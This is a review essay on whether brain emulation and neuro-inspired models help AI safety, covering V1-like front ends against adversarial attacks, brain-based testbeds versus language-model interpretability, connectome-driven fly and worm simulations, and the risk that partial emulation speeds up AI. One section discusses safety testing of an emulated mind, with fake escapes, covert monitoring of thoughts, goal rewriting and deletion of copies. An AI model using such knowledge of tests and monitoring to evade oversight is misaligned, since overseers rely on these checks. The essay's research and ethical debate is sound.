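*Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) describes this front end, which passes the image through a bank of filters that each respond to stripes of a particular width and direction. The designers chose the filters' properties at random from the ranges measured in real V1 neurons. Half of the 512 channels imitate "simple cells", which respond to a stripe only in the right position, and half imitate "complex cells", whose response depends less on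 its position. The front end then adds random noise like that of real neurons. Its weights stay fixed while the rest of the network learns.

Mineault and colleagues report that adding the front end raised accuracy under a strong attack on images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, by 37.1% for ResNet50, 36.4% for CORnet-S and 18.1% for AlexNet.

Later work suggests that a V1-like front end helps only if it matches the responses of real V1 neurons. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) found this by testing such networks on 15 kinds of image damage at five levels of severity. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* reports a further improvement from adding the stages of vision that come before the cortex.

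The protection also has trade-offs. According to *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024), removing the filters for fine detail made the network easier to attack but better at recognising blurred images. Another team responded by combining several V1 models, each suited to a different kind of attack or damage.

A more serious problem is that most of these experiments compared brain-like networks with networks that had no defence. The strongest ordinary defence is adversarial training, in which developers include altered images in the training data. Mineault and colleagues compared the two approaches in a small simulation, in which an artificial network that already resisted attacks stood in for the brain. A second network trained only on that network's answers classified 45% of attacked examples correctly. When it also learned to match the first network's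 internal activity, it reached 62%, but adversarial training reached 68%. Combining the two methods added at most one percentage point, about as much as doubling the computing used for training. In another simulation, the benefit of matching internal activity shrank and eventually disappeared as the activity became noisier, which is worrying because recordings of real neurons are noisy.

Brains may also be less resistant to such attacks than they once seemed. *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (2020) indicates that small, deliberate changes to an image can mislead primates too. The V1 experiments show that a mechanism from the brain can make an ordinary network safer in one respect, but not that it works better than a defence engineers found without studying the brain. Mineault and colleagues see only a narrow path for brain data to improve robustness directly,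 and put more hope in understanding the principles behind robustness.

### Whether findings transfer to language models

The V1 front end was at least added to the same kind of network that engineers already used to recognise images. Results from a lamp-seeking agent or an emulated person are harder to apply to a language model, which has a different structure and learns differently. The strongest objection to brain-structured testbeds is that researchers can already experiment directly on language models, which are the models people most need to understand.

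Language models are also far more accessible than brains. Mineault and colleagues note that AI researchers can read every weight and activation without noise, and give the model any input they like. They can copy the model's activity on one sentence into its processing of another to see what changes, or push the activity in a chosen direction. In one demonstration, this made a version of the language model Claude keep returning to the Golden Gate Bridge. Similar methods might suppress flattery or stop a model from repeating falsehoods. Researchers have also found circuits in language models that recall facts and do addition.

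Interpretability researchers are also beginning to set up their own tests. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) describes the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares interpretability methods across several models and publishes the results on an open leaderboard. The benchmark is a direct alternative to checking such tools on a network copied from a brain.

One reply is that researchers have complete access to language models and still don't fully understand them. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) finds that current methods typically explain only a narrow subset of a model's abilities, prompts or neurons. Similarly, in the chip experiment, Jonas and Kording could record everything and still missed how the chip worked. This is a reason to test methods on systems people understand, but those systems don't have to resemble a brain.

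Methods may transfer more easily than findings. *Understanding Large Language Models* notes that linear probes, a standard way to check what information a network layer contains, are essentially the same as a technique neuroscientists already used on brain scans. Neuroscience has therefore helped interpretability without anyone building a brain-structured model. Mineault and colleagues think interpretability researchers may already have adopted many of neuroscience's useful ideas, and that AI researchers' tools could now do more for neuroscience.

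A better reply is that future AI may not be much like today's language models. If developers build agents that start with innate drives and keep learning throughout their lives, experiments on a model with fixed weights, trained on vast amounts of human text, could miss the most important problems. Brain-structured testbeds would then be the closest available guide.

How much this matters depends on how likely brain-like AI is. Suppose all of the testbed's findings would apply to brain-like AI, and a fifth would apply to other advanced AI. If there is a 10% chance that advanced AI will be brain-like, then on average 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 28% of the findings would be useful. If the chance were 50%, the figure would be 60%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that if brain-like AI is unlikely, the testbed's value depends mostly on whether its findings transfer to other kinds of AI.

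Language models also have an advantage in timing. Mineault and colleagues estimate that the number of neurons researchers can record at once doubles every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging, while the computing used for AI doubles every six to ten months. Testbeds that depend on new brain data could therefore fall further behind the AI systems they are meant to help make safe. The lamp experiment needs no new recordings, and researchers can use it to study how goals form without human text, which they cannot do with an ordinary language model. Brain-structured testbeds seem most worthwhile for small experiments like this one.

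### What researchers would owe a test subject

Language models may be convenient test subjects, but a specimen of human values would have to be an emulation, and an accurate emulation might be able to suffer. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, examine this problem through the story of Emma, a human emulation that a company builds in 2080 from the scans of thousands of volunteers. The company wants to be sure that she is safe before it sells her labour, so it tests her much as a careful safety researcher would:

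| What the company does | Why a tester would want it | How it may wrong Emma |
|---|---|---|
| Makes her believe she has escaped | To see what she does when she thinks she is free | Deception |
| Monitors her thoughts without telling her | She might behave differently if she knew | Surveillance |
| Puts her through betrayal and bereavement | To check that her goals survive distress | Infliction of suffering |
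| Rewrites her goals after a bad choice | To remove dangerous aims | Brainwashing |
| Deletes copies that turn out badly | To start again from a better version | Destruction |

Bradley and Saad list five more possible wrongs: creating Emma for such a purpose, exploiting her labour, confining her, stunting her abilities and denying her any political voice. They argue that whoever tests a being like Emma must avoid or justify each of these wrongs, though they do not predict that every emulation would suffer all ten.

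The expected mistreatment is large even if software probably isn't conscious, because the tests are so long. Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to give at least a 50% chance that Emma is conscious and has moral interests. They consider it unreasonable, on present evidence, to give less than a 1% chance that her interests matter as much as an ordinary human's. In the story, the company spends about ten million years of Emma's subjective time controlling and testing her goals, so even a 1% chance amounts to an expected 100,000 years of mistreating someone who matters as much as a human.

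Bradley and Saad argue that the company can't make up for this by giving Emma a great deal of pleasure afterwards, because a gift does not cancel a wrong, and pleasure for a later copy doesn't benefit a copy the company has already deleted. Asking for her consent doesn't solve the problem either. Consent has to be informed, but many of the tests work only if she doesn't know what is happening. The company has also shaped the attitudes that would lead her to agree. Switching off her capacity for pain might damage other abilities, and it would make her a worse model of human values, since much of what people care about involves avoiding pain.

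The strongest reply is that testing Emma could prevent a catastrophe for everyone else. Bradley and Saad allow that this might justify some harm in principle, but they would require a very strong case, because people have often excused atrocities against another group by appealing to the good of their own. They are also wary of a company that says it must cut corners because its rivals will, since the race they all fear becomes more likely if every company reasons this way. They conclude that developers should delay creating such systems until they have resolved these problems, though they do not claim that ethical testing is impossible.

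The objection is strongest against using an emulation as a specimen, because the features that make it informative about people also make it more likely to have experiences like theirs. The objection is much weaker against a model of V1 or an agent with a simple appetite, though nobody can say exactly where moral concern should begin. Copying only selected parts of the brain, as Mineault and colleagues recommend, therefore has an ethical advantage as well as a practical one.

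Moving the experiments to language models would not entirely remove the problem. Bradley and Saad extend their argument to highly capable successors of today's models, some of which may show enough signs of consciousness to deserve moral consideration. The evidence of consciousness would be stronger for an emulation, because it would share the causal organisation of a brain that was certainly conscious. Researchers would therefore have good reason to use a simpler system if they could answer the same question with it.

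## The case that partial success is dangerous

Emulation research could change how AI develops even if it never produces an emulation. If a team worked on the human brain for twenty years and then ran out of money, it would leave behind better microscopes, maps of brain tissue and models of how neurons learn, all of which AI developers could use. But the resulting AI would not inherit anyone's values, because nobody would have copied a whole person.

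### Bostrom's ranking and Eth's curve

Bostrom raised this worry in *Superintelligence*. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, sets out the reasoning by comparing three routes to AGI:

| Route | How tidy the design is | Where its values come from |
|---|---|---|
| De novo AI | Tidiest, because people design it from scratch | Developers have to specify or teach them |
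| Neuromorphic AI | Messier, because it borrows from the brain | Developers have to specify or teach them |
| Emulation | Perhaps the messiest | The person who supplied the brain |

Bostrom considers neuromorphic AI the least safe. A messy design is harder to align with any chosen set of values, and a system that borrows only some features of the brain has no built-in compassion to make up for it. Eth draws a J-shaped curve of an AI's expected safety against its similarity to a human brain. As similarity increases, expected safety first falls, then rises steeply once the copy is close enough to include human values. The curve illustrates an argument and is not based on data.

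The difference between de novo and neuromorphic AI looks smaller now than it did in 2017. Developers train today's language models instead of writing them line by line, so the models are messy too. They also learn a lot about human values from text. But the other half of the argument, which matches Barrett and Baum's warning about human cognition without human motivations, doesn't depend on how messy de novo AI is.

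Bostrom suggested that even someone who thinks emulation is safer than de novo AI might do better to promote de novo AI, because work on emulation could produce neuromorphic AI first. Eth accepts this as a general rule but looks for a technology that would help emulation more than it helps neuromorphic AI.

### Eth's case for nanoscale probes

Eth's candidate is the nanoscale neural probe, which is small enough to record what happens inside and between cells in a living brain. Nobody has built probes that can do this across large circuits. Eth thinks emulation is unlikely without them, because much of the brain's processing happens inside cells and at synapses, and slices of dead tissue show structure but not activity. Neuromorphic AI could probably do without them, because an engineer who doesn't know how one part of the brain works can replace it with a different algorithm that does the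 same job.

Sandberg and Bostrom thought that scanning dead tissue and experimenting on living neurons could supply enough detail, in which case probes would matter less. Eth also concedes that probes would speed up neuromorphic AI compared with de novo AI. He still favours them because he expects emulation and neuromorphic AI to arrive close together, with de novo AI further from both in time. A few years' help is therefore more likely to change whether emulation arrives before neuromorphic AI than whether neuromorphic AI arrives before de novo AI.

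The dates in this table are invented. In each case, probes bring neuromorphic AI forward by five years and emulation by ten:

| Invented case | Order without probes | Order with probes |
|---|---|---|
| De novo AI is far behind | Neuromorphic 2060, emulation 2063, de novo 2090 | Emulation 2053, neuromorphic 2055, de novo 2090 |
| De novo AI is far ahead | De novo 2035, neuromorphic 2060, emulation 2063 | De novo 2035, emulation 2053, neuromorphic 2055 |
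| Emulation is far behind | De novo 2058, neuromorphic 2060, emulation 2080 | Neuromorphic 2055, de novo 2058, emulation 2070 |

If de novo AI is far behind, probes do what Eth hopes. If it is far ahead, probes don't change which technology comes first. This case looks closest to the present, since many forecasts now put AGI in the 2030s. If emulation is far behind, probes cause the outcome Bostrom feared. Eth's proposal therefore works only if emulation would follow soon after neuromorphic AI.

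### Why the harm would come before the benefit

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that the gap between partial and complete emulation would be long. The author doesn't object to a finished emulation. It would carry large risks, but the author thinks AI built from scratch will most likely wipe out humanity, so an emulated person who might prevent this would be well worth those risks. The objection is to the research that leads there:

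1. A brain has many components, and some are much harder to reproduce than others, so partial emulations will come long before a complete one.
2. Some of those partial emulations will contain part of what makes brains intelligent, and AI developers will use them.
3. An emulation will have human values only if nearly all of its components are right.
4. Research that makes real progress but stops short will therefore make AI more capable without producing anyone trustworthy.

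On this view the research does harm until it has almost completely succeeded, and most programmes that get anywhere will stop before that point.

The first premise would be false if scientists spent 95% of a project building a scanner that showed them nothing, then captured the whole brain at once. The author thinks this is very unlikely because the obstacles differ too much. Some brain areas are easier to reach than others, some cell types are rare, and some processes take milliseconds while others take days. Each scanning method also gives up something, such as coverage, detail or speed. The author would count even a very accurate long-term model of a single neuron as a partial emulation.

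The author supports the second premise with the example of AI safety research, saying that researchers who worked openly on the ideas behind AGI have sped up AI without working out how to align it. The AI industry is good at finding uses for such ideas, and Flourish is already looking for them in the brain. The author accepts that few ideas seem to have passed from neuroscience to AI so far, but says this is because neuroscience has not yet got very far.

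The third premise has the least support. The author believes that many features of the brain are each necessary for decent values, but calls the post's examples "somewhat fanciful" and says that real cases of brain abnormality would be better evidence. The effects of drugs provide some real evidence. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* notes that common antidepressants alter how people process emotions, and infers that an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might have a noticeably different personality. That suggests values are fragile, but not that nearly every component has to be right.

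### Attempts to avoid the dangerous middle

A team might hope to shorten the gap by using machine learning for whatever it couldn't measure. If it knew a brain's wiring but not how the synapses change with experience, it could train an artificial learning rule until the model did well on memory tests. Many rules would pass, and nothing in the training would favour the human one. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes a hypothetical emulation that behaves just like a person for 30 seconds, then slowly turns into something alien as its substitute learning rules change it.

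The safety case for emulation depends on copying a human brain, so it weakens with every component that a team trains instead of copying. Usefulness is easier to train for than likeness to a human, because it is easier to measure. The team would end up with a more capable but less human system, and would have shown AI developers how to build one. This objection is strongest when the team trains the model only to perform well. If the team fitted each of the model's synapse rules to measurements of real human synapses, the result could be much closer to a copy.

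Another idea is to keep everything secret until the emulation is finished. The author doubts that anyone could do this for such a large and complex project, which would take many years. People change jobs and take what they know with them. Outsiders who learn only that something is possible may also work out how to do it themselves.

A team could instead try to copy the brain without understanding it. This would make sense with a scanner that recorded every atom, because the team would simulate all the atoms and, if that failed, close down and publish nothing. Real projects have to simplify, so they would end up testing models of small pieces of the brain. Anyone with the tools to copy a whole brain could also copy a small piece of cortex, the part that AI developers would most like to reproduce.

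The author admits to giving little argument that copying alone would fail. But a critic in the comments, apparently Byrnes, agrees that copying alone is impractical. He says that even the fastest modern computer could not run *Pong*, a 1972 video game, at full speed by simulating the individual transistors in its chips.

Finally, a team could leave out the slow molecular processes behind learning and reproduce only the brain's fast electrical signals. This might keep the dangerous algorithms out of AI developers' hands. But such a frozen emulation would be accurate for perhaps 30 seconds, not ten minutes. The author guesses that it would be about as useful as the language models people already have.

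### Whether a leak would matter

One commenter proposes emulating flies and mice first, so that researchers could check each emulation against the real animal before moving to a larger brain. The commenter also claims that an emulated mouse would never become superintelligent. The author replies that somebody else could take the emulated mouse's cortex, make it much larger and train it.

The commenter also doubts that engineers would learn new principles from a brain scan, because they haven't learned any from full access to language models. But AI developers could train the enlarged mouse cortex without understanding it.

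The same commenter argues that a leak would hardly matter, since AI companies are making rapid progress anyway. The author answers that the plan for emulation assumes a human brain can do something decisive that those companies' systems can't. If that assumption is right, this ability would be running on a computer before the emulation was complete, and developers could take it. If it is wrong, the emulation would not be powerful enough to help.

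The dilemma is not clear-cut, because supporters of emulation mainly want a mind they can trust, and trustworthiness might appear only in the finished copy. But they also want that mind to work quickly enough to make a difference, so they can't avoid the dilemma entirely. The paper adds that even if governments banned AGI research, emulation research could undermine the ban by uncovering new algorithms.

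### Byrnes on connectomics

In 2023, Byrnes argued that better connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons, would probably reduce the risk from AI. His argument builds on his division of the brain into learning and steering parts. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* cites it as a possible exception.

According to the comments apparently by Byrnes, the most useful thing AI developers could take from the cortex is its way of figuring out new things. A connectome wouldn't help much with this, because it is a snapshot that might show what an animal had learned but not how its brain learned it. Researchers have also published thousands of studies of the cortex, so a complete map would add little to what AI developers could already read.

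Byrnes describes the part of the brain that produces innate drives as a tangle of a few thousand groups of neurons, each with its own job, such as keeping track of loneliness. He estimates that researchers carefully characterise about ten of these groups a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A connectome would help researchers decide which groups to study first, but it wouldn't by itself reveal which cells produce compassion.

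In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne similarly argue that existing maps leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour, and that these circuits could help people design reward functions for AI.

Byrnes thinks knowledge of how human drives work is safer to publish because developers can build a powerful learner without it. The post agrees that research on rewards is probably safe, but doubts that it would be enough. It argues that to know what a very intelligent mind will end up doing, researchers must understand whether its values survive as it reflects and changes itself, and that they can't learn this without studying intelligence directly.

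Byrnes and the author differ mainly over how much extra risk is worth taking for progress on alignment. Byrnes would accept a small chance of speeding up AI, while the author puts much more weight on delay. But Byrnes accepts that a project to build a complete human emulation would probably do harm. The author accepts that connectomics alone would not produce an emulation, and doesn't know whether it would help AI developers.

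Timing is a practical problem for Byrnes's plan. He suggests a basic human connectome might be ready around 2040, or in 2050 or later if funding or technology falls short. If the first AGI arrives in the 2030s, the map would come too late to inform its design. Maps of the relevant regions in smaller brains could arrive sooner, but a mouse's social drives may be a poor guide to a person's.

### The estimate of one day

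*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts a number on the danger. The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research before AGI would bring AGI forward by only about a day. Its author says that Claude helped extensively with the rough calculations. In symbols, the estimate is:

acceleration in years = F × ($100 million ÷ S)

Here F is the fraction of AI progress that comes from neuroscience, and S is the world's annual spending on the relevant neuroscience. The number of years until AGI cancels out because a longer wait gives neuroscience more time to contribute but also makes the $100 million a smaller share of the total spent on it by then.

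| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience's share of AI progress | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| The project's share of a year's relevant neuroscience | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| Acceleration | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

The memo labels the last row as days "per year of AI timeline", but since the timeline cancels out, these should be totals.

The central value of 3% rests on history and spending. The memo's author classifies the main innovations in deep learning by how much they owed to neuroscience, and puts neuroscience's share at 20% over the field's whole history, about 5% over the past 15 years and almost nothing over the past five. The world spends $100–200 billion a year on AI research and development, and $2–4 billion on neuroscience relevant to computation. If neuroscience contributed much more than its share of this spending, about 2%, AI companies would be making an enormous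 mistake by not funding more of it.

Some of the assumptions are doubtful. The memo uses $2–4 billion for neuroscience spending in that comparison but $1–2 billion when it calculates the project's share. Using $3 billion in both places would cut the central estimate to about 0.4 days, which makes little difference to the conclusion.

A more important problem is that the calculation treats spending on emulation like spending on average neuroscience. Critics worry about emulation research because it aims to reproduce everything that makes a brain intelligent. We can't tell from history whether they are right. Neuroscience may have contributed little to AI because AI doesn't need it, or because neuroscientists haven't yet made the most useful discoveries.

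An average can also hide a small chance of a large effect. The memo considers a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience produces a breakthrough worth five years of AI progress. That averages one year per decade, or 10%, which is the high value in the table. But only a share of this speedup is attributed to the project, in proportion to its budget. An expected acceleration of 0.8 days equals about a 1 in 2,400 chance of bringing AGI forward by five years. If a $100 million emulation project had a 1% chance of doing so, the expected acceleration would be 18 days.

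The estimate and the argument against emulation research also concern projects of different sizes. A budget of $100 million would be far too small to pay for a human emulation, while the most serious danger comes from a programme that gets most of the way to one. A small grant could therefore be nearly harmless even if a much larger programme would be dangerous.

### How much AI developers could learn from the brain

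Whether partial success is dangerous depends mostly on how much AI developers could gain from knowledge of the brain. A partial emulation adds little if developers can already invent something as good as whatever neuroscientists find. But if the brain has a much better way of learning that developers would otherwise miss for decades, even one accurate model of a piece of cortex could matter a great deal.

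The danger of partial success also depends on the order of discovery. Jain and Lichtman (2026) argue that AI will drive much of the further progress in mapping brains. If so, AI will already be highly capable by the time the most revealing results arrive, and they will improve it less. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* allows for a related exception if another group discovers the brain's dangerous algorithms first but has not yet turned them into a powerful AI. An emulation project would then have little left to reveal, and racing to complete it might make sense.

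An experiment could provide more direct evidence. Researchers could measure a learning rule in cortex, build it into an otherwise ordinary AI model, and compare it with the best standard training using the same amount of computing. A third model, trained with a random variation of the measured rule, would show whether the biological details mattered. The case against emulation research would be stronger if the measured rule performed best and its advantage grew with the size of the model. If engineers could match it without studying the brain, the memo's low estimate would look more plausible.

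Work at companies such as Flourish is a less controlled test. If a newly discovered brain mechanism produced a large, repeatable improvement in a model, that would be strong evidence of danger. Failure would be weaker evidence against it, because a company might have copied the wrong mechanism or measured it badly. Existing maps of the cortex can't settle the question either. If a connectome mainly records what an animal has learned, failing to improve AI with one is little evidence about what developers could do with the brain's learning rules.

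The learning rules are probably the most dangerous knowledge to release, and an emulation can't do a person's work without them. Maps of the circuits behind innate drives look much safer, because they would do little to help AI developers build a better learner. A funder could support the maps without supporting the search for learning rules. A critic of emulation research doubts that funders can reliably tell safe projects from harmful ones, and compares them to buyers on a used-car lot who know there is a good deal somewhere but can't tell which car it is. This doubt is a good reason to demand strong evidence before funding research on how the cortex learns, but a weaker reason to reject a project that maps only the hypothalamus.

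## How much behaviour comes from a wiring diagram?

A wiring diagram doesn't show how neurons respond to their inputs, so anyone building a working model has to measure those responses, assume them or find them by training the model. Small animals are the best test of how much behaviour the wiring explains, because researchers have complete or nearly complete maps of their wiring and can compare each model with the living animal.

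### The worm

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. Researchers published its first connectome in 1986, combining data from several animals. Zanichelli and colleagues count about ten more complete worm connectomes since then, covering both sexes and five stages of development. An ordinary computer can easily run 302 simple model neurons, so a lack of maps or computing power doesn't explain why nobody has a complete digital worm.

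OpenWorm, an open-source project, and BAAIWorm, a model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, connect a simulation of a worm's nervous system to a simulated body. Zanichelli and colleagues find that the best worm models now reproduce basic behaviours by letting neurons, body and surroundings affect one another. BAAIWorm moves but does not learn from experience.

Even for the worm, researchers lack the data to check a model fully. They can record only about half of its neurons at once. They mostly use calcium imaging, which detects active cells by their fluorescence and is usually too slow to show single spikes.

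### A fly brain without training

The most informative test of wiring so far comes from the fruit fly. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes an untrained model of 127,400 neurons from the brain of an adult female.

They took the number of synapses between each pair of neurons from the connectome. To decide whether a neuron excites or inhibits others, they relied on software that predicts from the microscope images which chemical it releases. In every other respect the neurons are identical. Each is a point neuron of the "leaky integrate-and-fire" kind, whose voltage leaks back towards a resting level between inputs. Two equations describe it:

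dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V_rest is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts (mV), and g is the input it is receiving. T is 20 milliseconds and sets how quickly the voltage responds, while τ is 5 milliseconds and sets how quickly the input fades. When an upstream neuron spikes, g rises by 0.275 mV for each synapse between the two cells if the upstream neuron is excitatory, and falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory. The neuron spikes when its voltage reaches −45 mV, then returns to rest.

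When a resting neuron in the model receives one spike through ten excitatory synapses, its input g jumps by 2.75 mV but decays so quickly that the voltage rises by only about 0.43 mV. To fire, the neuron needs a rise of 7 mV, which a single spike could produce only by arriving through about 160 synapses. The model's neurons therefore usually need many spikes close together to fire.

Shiu and colleagues adjusted only the 0.275 mV and took all the other values from earlier experiments and models. They chose 0.275 mV so that strong activity in the fly's sugar-sensing neurons would make the motor neuron MN9 fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the proboscis, the mouthpart that a fly extends to eat.

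The team checked whether this response depended on the fly's actual wiring. With the real connection strengths, activating the sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire in every simulation. When they shuffled the strengths at random, MN9 fired in one simulation out of 100.

One surprising prediction of the model was that a group of taste neurons known as Ir94e suppresses feeding. Earlier work had suggested that these neurons attract flies to food with a little salt. Shiu and colleagues tested the prediction in living flies, using genetic changes that let them switch the neurons on with light. With the neurons switched on, the flies were less likely to extend the proboscis towards weak sugar water. They still extended it towards strong sugar water, which the model had also predicted.

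The model also predicted activity better than a count of synapses did. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The counts alone would lead one to expect both groups to activate it. The model predicted that only the first would, and imaging in living flies confirmed this. In the model, three inhibitory neurons cancel the second group's effect, though nobody has tested that explanation in a fly.

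### Where the 95% comes from

Futurism reported that the model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. Shiu and colleagues' own overall figure is 91%, for the 164 predictions they were able to test. The higher number may come from their largest experiment, in which they activated 106 types of neuron one type at a time and watched whether the fly lifted its proboscis:

| | Fly lifted its proboscis | Fly did not |
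|---|---|---|
| Model predicted that it would | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted that it would not | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But most types have nothing to do with feeding, so always predicting "no movement" would have scored 87%. The model found ten of the 14 types that did lift the proboscis, which is a more demanding measure. Excluding this experiment, 84% of its predictions were correct. That is still impressive for a model with one adjusted value, but it applies to feeding and antennal grooming, not to a fly's movements in general.

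Some of the errors have identifiable causes. Every neuron in the model is silent until something activates it, and inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. The model therefore missed an inhibitory cell type called Phantom, which probably promotes feeding by quieting another inhibitory neuron. It also missed a cell type called Usnea, which seems to work through neuropeptides, signalling molecules that the model leaves out. Blocking neuropeptide processing in Usnea had the same effect on the fly as silencing the cell.

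Similar signals may explain part of the difficulty with the worm. Shiu and colleagues cite experiments in which the worm's anatomical connections alone poorly predicted how activity spread through its nervous system, apparently because some signals travel outside synapses.

The fly model also depends on an assumption that can't be read from the wiring. Glutamate, one of the chemicals that neurons release, can either excite or inhibit fly neurons. Shiu and colleagues assumed that it always inhibits. When they kept the same wiring but assumed the opposite, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and its false-alarm rate in the large experiment rose from 1% to 16%.

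### Wiring plus a task

Training can supply some of what the wiring diagram leaves out. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) models the circuits that a fly uses to detect motion. The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections.

The synapse counts came from several maps of small regions. This part of the fly's brain repeats the same circuit for each point in the visual field, so the team combined the maps into one circuit and repeated it 721 times. They used data on gene activity to infer which connections excite and which inhibit.

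The team assumed that all neurons of a type behave alike, and that ten synapses between two given types are twice as strong as five. This left 734 unknown values instead of more than a million. The unknowns were a resting voltage and a response speed for each cell type, and a strength per synapse for each pair of connected types.

To find these values, Lappalainen and colleagues trained the model on video clips to support the standard computer-vision task of working out how everything in a scene is moving. A small additional network read the answer from the model's activity. This network received the activity from only one instant at a time, so it could not detect motion by itself, and the model had to compare past and present. The training used no recordings of real neurons.

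The team trained 50 versions and compared them with results from 26 earlier studies. For 32 cell types, experimenters already knew whether the cell responds more to brightening or to dimming, and the models' median prediction was right for all 32. The models also correctly predicted that the neurons called T4 and T5 detect the direction of motion and that the cells feeding into them have no preferred direction.

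Lappalainen and colleagues then tested models that lacked either the training or the detailed wiring. With the full wiring but random values for the 734 unknowns, the models still predicted well whether cells prefer brightening or dimming, but predicted poorly which cells detect direction. With training but only a coarse map of which types connect, they predicted neural activity poorly. So the wiring alone accounts for some of what these neurons do, but direction detection also depends on strengths and timings that the map doesn't show.

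This method works only if somebody knows what a circuit is for. Researchers have studied motion detection in flies for decades, so they could choose a suitable training task. It is much less clear what task would train a whole brain, since a fly also has to court, sleep and decide when to stop eating.

### Predicting the activity of a fish brain

Researchers can use the larval zebrafish to test models without choosing a task. They can image about 80% of its brain at once, more than in any other animal, so they can test how well a model predicts what the neurons will do next. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the first standard benchmarks for this, which are meant to give a model both past recordings and the connectome.

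The zebrafish connectome isn't finished. Several teams have imaged whole brains in enough detail to see synapses, and software has traced the cells, but people are still correcting its mistakes. Until they finish, a model's good score at predicting neural activity mainly shows that past activity helps predict future activity. It will be more useful to measure how much the predictions improve when the model is also given the wiring.

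A mere simulation could produce even a very good forecast, so Zanichelli and colleagues want tests to also cover behaviour in a body and responses to deliberate interference, such as silencing a group of cells.

Models of single circuits in the fish have already had some success. One simulation based on wiring accurately predicted activity in a circuit that helps control eye position. Models with a simulated body have reproduced how fish swim along with moving surroundings.

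### Eon Systems' virtual fly

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae and then eats. According to Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, the company's chief executive seemed to confirm on X that Eon had uploaded a fruit fly.

Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest and describes the work as an integration of existing parts. The brain is Shiu and colleagues' model, and Shiu is now Eon's head of engineering. The body is NeuroMechFly, a published physical model with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the software passes information about the surroundings to the brain model, reads a few of its neurons and uses their activity to direct the body.

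Those few neurons belong to a group called descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the rest of the body. A fly has more than 1,000 of them. The brain model decides which commands to give, but other software turns them into movements:

| Behaviour | What the brain model contributes | What comes from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | Activity in a neuron that controls forward speed | Leg movements, from controllers trained to imitate real flies |
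| Turning towards food | Activity in two kinds of steering neuron | The amount of turning for a given level of activity, which Eon chose by hand |
| Grooming | Activity in grooming neurons when virtual dust touches the antennae | The brushing movement of the legs |
| Feeding | Activity in MN9 and related neurons when the fly touches sugar | The link between this activity and the body |

The fly also has a version of Lappalainen and colleagues' visual system model, but Eon calls the model's activity "somewhat 'decorative'" because it has little effect on the fly's behaviour.

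Walking is the most impressive part of the video, but it depends least on the connectome. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the counterpart of the spinal cord, turn commands from the brain into coordinated steps. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critique on Substack, points out that Eon simulates none of these neurons.

Eon compares its descending neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let an observer predict much of what the car will do without simulating the engine. This is a reasonable way to study how a fly chooses between actions, but it means the "engine" in the video did not come from the fly's wiring.

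Independent scientists doubted that the choice of brain mattered much to the walking. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga, one of Lappalainen's co-authors, says any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. The Transmitter also reports that Eon trained its fly by deep reinforcement learning, while Eon's own account describes controllers trained by imitation. Either way, training produced the leg movements. Shiu partly accepted the criticism, saying the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that "digital twin" or "embodied model" might be better terms.

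The question is hard for outsiders to settle. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted in March that Eon had released code for the brain model, which was already public, but not for the new part that connects it to a body. Weeks later, The Transmitter reported that the company still hadn't published the details.

Eon's account doesn't include one useful test, which would be to shuffle the connections in the brain model and change nothing else. The fly would probably still walk smoothly whenever its speed neuron fired, because the controllers produce the steps. But it would rarely eat when it touched sugar, judging by the shuffled simulations in which MN9 almost never fired. If so, the wiring would explain the decision to eat but not the smooth walking.

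### A worm's brain in a fly's body

A team led by Bing Wen Brunton at the University of Washington showed that a convincing walk proves little about the simulated nervous system behind it. In *The digital sphinx*, a preprint that appeared two weeks after Eon's announcement, the team connected a simulation of the worm's nervous system to a model of a fly's body. They used deep reinforcement learning to train an artificial network to translate activity in the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The combined model learned to walk, although a worm's nervous system contains nothing for controlling legs.

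Benjamin Cowley, a neuroscientist who did not take part, told The Transmitter that the activity of even 300 neurons is varied enough for a trained network to convert it into realistic steps. He suggests that anyone building such a model should check whether randomly connected neurons do just as well.

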